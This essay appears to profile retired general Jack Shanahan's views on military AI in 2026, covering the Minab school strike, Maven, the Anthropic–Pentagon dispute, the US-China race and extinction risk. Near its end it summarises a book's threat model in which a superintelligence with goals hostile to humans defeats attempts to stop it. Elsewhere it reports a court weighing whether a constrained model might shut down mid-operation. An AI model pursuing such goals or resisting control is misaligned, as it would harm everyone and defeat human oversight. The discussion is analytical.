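On February 28, the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, most of them children. An American official told NPR that a preliminary US assessment found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026).

Shanahan did not think AI was to blame, but he told the Council's moderator that he had few facts and was relying on instinct from 36 years in uniform. He believed the site was a deliberate target, listed in an existing database as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that people had failed to notice from newer images that it now contained a school. He suspected that Central Command had too few targeting experts. He thought AI might even have caught the mistake by checking public sources such as Google Maps, but said he could only speculate about whether the Maven Smart System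 had received that information.

In March, Albergotti (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, based on interviews with former officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said analysts had missed public information that showed the school, as well as new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images. Reviewers should have looked at the target again in the last day or two before the strike, and could have asked for a computer vision check. Albergotti could not establish whether anyone did.

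Later reports fit the idea of an outdated database. In July, Σγούρδου (2026), relaying a CNN story for HuffPost Greece, wrote that US military personnel had ignored warnings about old entries in the database. In September, experts working for the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which would rule out a stray missile or spillover from an attack on the nearby Guard compound. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The White House rejected the report. The UN finding is compatible with Shanahan's explanation, because someone who mistook the school for a military building would have aimed at it.

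But this evidence doesn't rule out a role for AI. Central Command was using AI to rank targets that day, and the software could have moved an old entry up the list or made it easier to approve without further checking. No official account has established whether it did either. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, and Egypt Independent reported that, according to members of Congress, Central Command has had an initial version since April. Shanahan's view that AI was probably not the root cause is reasonable on this evidence, but the claim in Albergotti's headline that humans, not AI, were to blame is too strong.

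### Can AI reduce civilian harm?

After Minab, the military did roughly what Shanahan had hoped for. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarizes reporting by Bloomberg, describes dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System so that it can flag inconsistencies in intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The system still cannot correct outdated entries in the official databases. Its warnings will also help only if staff act on them, and staff may have ignored warnings before Minab.

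Meanwhile the Pentagon has been removing the people whose job was to protect civilians. In 2025 it ended a program that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. Current and former officials told Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, that the program would almost certainly have reduced the harm. Central Command's civilian harm team shrank from ten people to one, according to Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*. Shanahan had wanted AI to give analysts more time to review targets. At the Council he said he used to make that argument all the time but was no longer sure of it, because the pressure to "do more" had become so intense.

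Shabibi (2026) challenges the hope in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, an investigation The Intercept published in November with the monitoring group Airwars. It reports that civilian deaths rose as the military adopted AI and finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or less harmful. It opens with the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven's software detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm laborers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

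If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was treating the people inside it as a threat. Better detection can therefore endanger more civilians unless the humans who judge what it finds also improve.

A rise in deaths does not by itself show that AI was the cause. The number of strikes, the places where troops are fighting and the rules for protecting civilians can all change over the same period. Investigators would need to know which strikes used AI and compare them with similar strikes that did not. Shabibi also writes that the military fielded many of these systems years earlier than anyone had known, so any before-and-after comparison depends on the date chosen. The finding that nobody has shown a benefit is stronger, because it does not require proof that AI caused the deaths.

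Shanahan's hope and Shabibi's headline could also both be true. Suppose, using invented figures, that analysts working alone approve 100 targets a week and get 5% of them wrong, which leads to five mistaken strikes. With AI they approve 600 and get only 2% wrong, which leads to twelve. The number of mistakes has more than doubled even though the error rate has fallen by more than half, which is why Shanahan's complaint about target counts matters as much as his interest in accuracy.

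He wants the military to settle the question with data, by comparing how well humans, machines, and the two together perform. He has long worried that people demand perfection from machines while forgetting how often humans err. In the little public data available, machines do worse than humans. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures, first published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, and less than 30% in bad conditions, while human analysts identified 84%. Those figures are too old to describe today's system. They also measure only object recognition, which is one part of deciding whether a strike is lawful, and they leave out the combination of human and machine that the military uses.

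A proper test would compare analysts alone, software alone, and analysts using the software. Each would assess past targets under wartime deadlines, and the results would be checked against what investigators have since established about those targets. Analysts using the software could do worse than analysts alone if they defer to it. Shanahan expects the combination to do best, but he called this "a little bit of an open book".

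### The price of review

However, every check takes time that an enemy may not allow. A missile launcher can fire and drive away within minutes of being seen. A commander who spends ten more minutes on review may spare a family living nearby, or may let the launcher hit a barracks. Extra months of testing carry a similar risk if China or Russia fields a good autonomous weapon first. Shanahan predicted in 2019 that rivals with fewer scruples would gain only a temporary advantage, but that could be enough to win a short war.

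The argument is strongest for moving targets and much weaker for a building like the one in Minab, which was probably on a list long before the war. Most of Shanahan's lifecycle also takes place before any fighting, so it would delay a weapon's arrival more than its use in battle. Kane and Chaudhry add that skipping tests may not save time, because operators bypass systems they do not trust. That is plausible when a system fails in obvious ways, but when its errors are hard to see, operators may trust it too much, and only the skipped tests would have revealed those errors.

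## How much of the alarm about frontier AI does he accept?

Shanahan shares much of the alarm about using current frontier models in combat. He also fears that the United States and China are pushing each other to deploy AI before it is ready. He doubts that AI will wipe out humanity, but he thinks governments should listen to some of the proposals from people who predict it will.

### Anthropic's two red lines

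He was bluntest about frontier models in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to punish Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and he sided with the company.

Anthropic was already a military supplier. Government staff used Claude widely, including on classified networks, and the company had loosened its terms for national security work. It kept two "red lines" that prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

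SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports a podcast interview in which Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, gave his side of the talks. He said he had put one scenario after another to the company. Anthropic offered an exception for a case where the United States had 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and another for a drone swarm. Michael decided that exceptions would not work because he could not predict everything the military might want from AI over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of his account.

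In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion. Officials threatened to cancel the contract, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that could let the military use Claude more widely without the company's consent. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. He refused on February 26.

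Shanahan responded on social media the same day. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic* that he wrote that people might expect him to take the Pentagon's side after Project Maven, but he was "sympathetic to Anthropic's position", more so than he had been to Google's in 2018. He called the red lines "reasonable" because LLMs were not ready for national security work, least of all in fully autonomous weapons. He also thought Anthropic was sincere and that "everyone loses in the end" from making it a target.

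O'Brien does not quote Shanahan explaining the comparison with Google. The Google petitioners wanted their company out of warfare technology altogether, whereas Anthropic wanted to keep supplying the military, with two exceptions. One of those exceptions matched Shanahan's own technical judgment.

### Who should decide?

The Pentagon's main reply, from its spokesman Sean Parnell, was that it would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". He added that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

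The Pentagon has a good case that an elected government, not a software company, should decide how to fight a war. A supplier that withdrew during a war could also get people killed, and Michael said he needed a partner who would not "wig out in the middle". But Anthropic was asking for contractual limits in advance, and the Pentagon could buy from someone else if it disliked them. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said the company had never objected to a particular operation. Shanahan told the Senate in 2019 that private companies may choose their contracts, and his sympathy for Anthropic is consistent with that.

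Michael's podcast remarks also weakened Parnell's assurance. He said he wanted a company that would work with him on autonomous systems, and he complained that Anthropic would not let the military use Claude to collect public information on people in bulk. Some of that collection may be lawful, so the two sides disagreed about real uses as well as who had the right to forbid them.

In March Hegseth labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the courts have split over the designations. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported that she found the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation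 by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

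The Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's tools without waiting for the outcome. It had done so by early October, according to a BBC story in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). It had planned to remove Claude by the end of August but took longer because so many systems used it, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the terms that Anthropic refused. The military therefore still uses LLMs, and Anthropic's red lines no longer limit how it uses them.

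### Are the models ready for war?

Shanahan made his strongest technical claim on LinkedIn, where he wrote that no LLM "in its current form" should be considered for a fully autonomous lethal weapon, and that it was "ludicrous even to suggest it". The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus reprinted the claim in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*.

This was a claim about LLMs, and Shanahan does not oppose every autonomous weapon, so Michael's best examples do not refute it. Michael asked who could object to a laser that shoots down drones by itself over a base full of sleeping soldiers. That laser needs fast, narrow tracking software rather than a model trained on text, and having only seconds to act is a good reason to use the simplest program that works. A drone swarm is a harder case, because an LLM might interpret a commander's orders, divide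 the work among the drones and choose what to attack, all of which older software would do badly. Shanahan's objection applies directly to using an LLM in this way.

The red lines did not cover the most important use of Claude in the following weeks. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude in the Iran war through the Maven Smart System, which recommends targets and is not itself an autonomous weapon. Shanahan had been more cautious about Claude than the company selling it. He had said that LLMs were "not ready for prime time in national security settings", which would include targeting.

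At the Council on Foreign Relations in June, he said he would have preferred a period of experiments and "sandbox" use first. In a sandbox, staff can give a model realistic work while keeping its answers out of real operations. He did not mind a model helping to write an order, but he worried that staff might surrender their own judgment to models that rank targets or develop courses of action. He said the companies themselves had advised the Pentagon to get independent evaluations, and he was "not convinced that is happening" before the models go into combat.

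The move away from Claude makes his request more urgent. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had switched to other models months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anything the military had learned about how Claude failed in Maven might not apply to its replacements. Michael said users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster, but neither remark is evidence that the models give more accurate answers about targets. Michael's wish for several suppliers is sensible because the military would no longer depend on one company, but each model needs its own tests.

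Shanahan told the Council that he liked "about 80 percent" of the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy. He objected to what he saw as speed at all costs, and to the way the strategy lumped responsible AI together with diversity programs, which he said were unrelated. He was angry about a line he recalled as "we will only use frontier models that provide the objective truth". He said frontier models don't provide objective truth, and he took the line as a sign that its writers misunderstood the technology.

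He is right about that, though the point is easy to overstate. A model can be right or wrong about whether a photograph shows a truck, but it is much less clear-cut whether the people inside are a threat, which was the question in Barakat's case. An officer who believes that the department buys only truthful models has less reason to check their output.

### Which of his reasons have lasted?

In September 2025, Shanahan called LLMs too brittle for nuclear intelligence work, and the following February he called them unready for national security work in general. Models have improved a great deal since then. His phrase "in its current form" applied to the LLMs of February, so it would be a mistake to cite it as a finding about the models of December. New tests are needed to determine whether newer models are reliable enough for a particular weapon, including tests against an enemy who is trying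 to fool them.

Shanahan's demand for independent evaluation applies however good the models are, because even a very capable model may fail in ways its users have not discovered. His worry about human judgment may grow as models improve, and he said in June that it was growing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations, and wary staff catch 80 of them. A better model makes only 25, but the staff trust it more and catch only five. In both cases, 20 mistakes reach the commander. The better model saves the staff some work but doesn't make the result any safer. This will not always happen, because a model could improve enough to outweigh the loss of vigilance.

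### The race with China

In his December 2023 statement to senators, Shanahan rejected the idea that the United States had already "lost" the AI race to China. He thought the Chinese military was having much the same trouble as the Pentagon in moving AI beyond small projects. He was more afraid of a "race to the bottom". Leaders in each country were convinced that the other was rapidly building military AI, and inflated claims about the technology made them more suspicious. He expected both countries to rush out systems that might be untested and unsafe.

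He suggested two remedies. The first was for US intelligence agencies to keep detailed, up-to-date comparisons of American, Chinese and Russian AI, including how the Chinese and Russian militaries are reorganizing to use it. The second was for the United States and China to hold official (Track 1) and unofficial (Track 2) talks on military AI, including defense experts who have worked on the technology.

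Shanahan has taken part in the unofficial talks himself. Before leaving for a US–China meeting in Thailand in 2024, he told Vincent (2024), in *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, that the purpose was to have "open and candid discussions" that might be impossible between officials. Participants in such meetings cannot commit their governments to anything, but they can explain what their own side means by a term like "human control" and learn more about what the other side fears. He returned to the subject in a March 2026 podcast, according to *Jack Shanahan* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank where he is an adjunct senior fellow.

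The talks also showed him how his Chinese counterparts interpreted American publicity. He told the Council in June that they were hearing only about how much AI the United States was using against Iran, and they assumed it would use AI everywhere, including in nuclear operations. The Americans said it would not, "but the headlines are the headlines".

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models, shows how such a misreading could start. In September, a senior official announced that more than two million people had used it in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). A planner in Beijing might conclude that the whole American military now uses AI. Yet the same month, a US official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil did not let the official build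 agents or connect it to email. If the planner responds to the headline by fielding a Chinese system early, and Beijing advertises it, the Pentagon has a new reason to hurry, even if neither government lied.

Even the Maven Smart System is hard to judge from outside. Shanahan said it was "a fair question to ask" how much of what it does is AI and how much is ordinary matching and combining of data.

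A 2025 episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* with Shanahan challenges the "AI arms race" narrative, according to its description (Frazier and Shanahan, 2025). Shanahan rejects the claim that China has already won, and he doesn't think the danger is a reason to give up testing. But it would be misleading to say that he sees no race, because his 2023 statement describes one, if an arms race only means that each side builds because the other is building.

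His own calls for speed are part of the problem. The 2023 statement that warned of a race to the bottom also said that the United States "cannot afford to slow down", and that a country which adopts AI quickly and thoroughly might gain a decisive advantage. A Chinese reader could take that as a reason to hurry. Shanahan answers that the military can move fast and still test properly. Proper testing would make American systems safer, but it would reassure China only if Chinese officials could see some of it or had other reasons to believe in it. The Pentagon could publish more about how it tests and which uses it has ruled out without disclosing how the systems work.

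Some secrecy and boasting may be useful, since a rival who overestimates American AI might decide not to start a war. But that rival might also put unsafe systems on alert. Shanahan gives more weight to the second possibility, and he has some reason to after what he heard from his Chinese counterparts.

By June 2026 he was telling the Council that the growing instability called for nonproliferation measures, guardrails or international agreements. "They're going to be hard to get, but you need something," he said. He did not say what an agreement should prohibit or how anyone would check compliance. In September, responding to calls for a slowdown, the Pentagon's top AI officer told Graham that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach." That is a reasonable objection to stopping alone, but Shanahan is asking for limits that bind both countries. Such limits are hard to negotiate because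 one country has to make the first offer, which may look like disarmament to people at home.

### Human extinction

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding. A superintelligence is an AI far better than humans at almost every kind of thinking.

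Yudkowsky and Soares argue that because developers train modern AI instead of writing out its behavior line by line, they cannot be sure what goals it will end up with. The two expect a superintelligence to have goals that leave no room for humans and to be able to defeat any attempt to stop it. People usually make a technology safe by learning from its early failures, but in their view the first serious failure here would leave nobody to learn from it. They therefore want an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, with strict monitoring of advanced chips. Governments would enforce the halt by military action if necessary.

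Marcus reprints Shanahan's endorsement of the book. In it, Shanahan says he is skeptical that the current path of AI development will lead to human extinction, but admits that this "may reflect a failure of imagination on my part". He praises the book as a reminder that every transformative technology has brought "both promise and peril", and says its proposals for global guardrails "deserve serious consideration".

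He openly disagrees with the book's thesis in his first sentence. Because endorsements are meant to sell books, that disagreement is more revealing than the compliments that follow. Yudkowsky and Soares would also resist his comparison with earlier technologies, because they think superintelligence would deny people the chance to learn from mistakes.

He also does not endorse a halt. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely can still want governments to prepare for it. Giving the proposals "serious consideration" could mean adopting a few, such as monitoring the largest collections of chips, and rejecting the rest. He does not say which ones he favors. "Guardrails" is also a mild word for a plan to stop the whole field, and that plan would be very hard to reconcile with his support for faster military adoption.

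The endorsement leaves the main question open because Shanahan does not explain his skepticism. He may doubt that anyone will build a superintelligence soon. In 2021 he still left even human-level AI to researchers looking 50 to 100 years ahead, and rapid progress since then has made that a weak reason for comfort. Or he may think people could control a superintelligence. Better AI would not by itself refute that belief, but he would need an argument for it, which the endorsement does not contain.

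He does not seem to have given a probability or a date for extinction since then. CNAS's *AI, Trust, and the Future of Warfare* (2026), which describes a podcast he recorded for release that July, mentions his career, new organizations and trust, but does not mention a forecast of this kind. The catastrophe he discussed at length in September was nuclear war, which could happen without a superintelligence.
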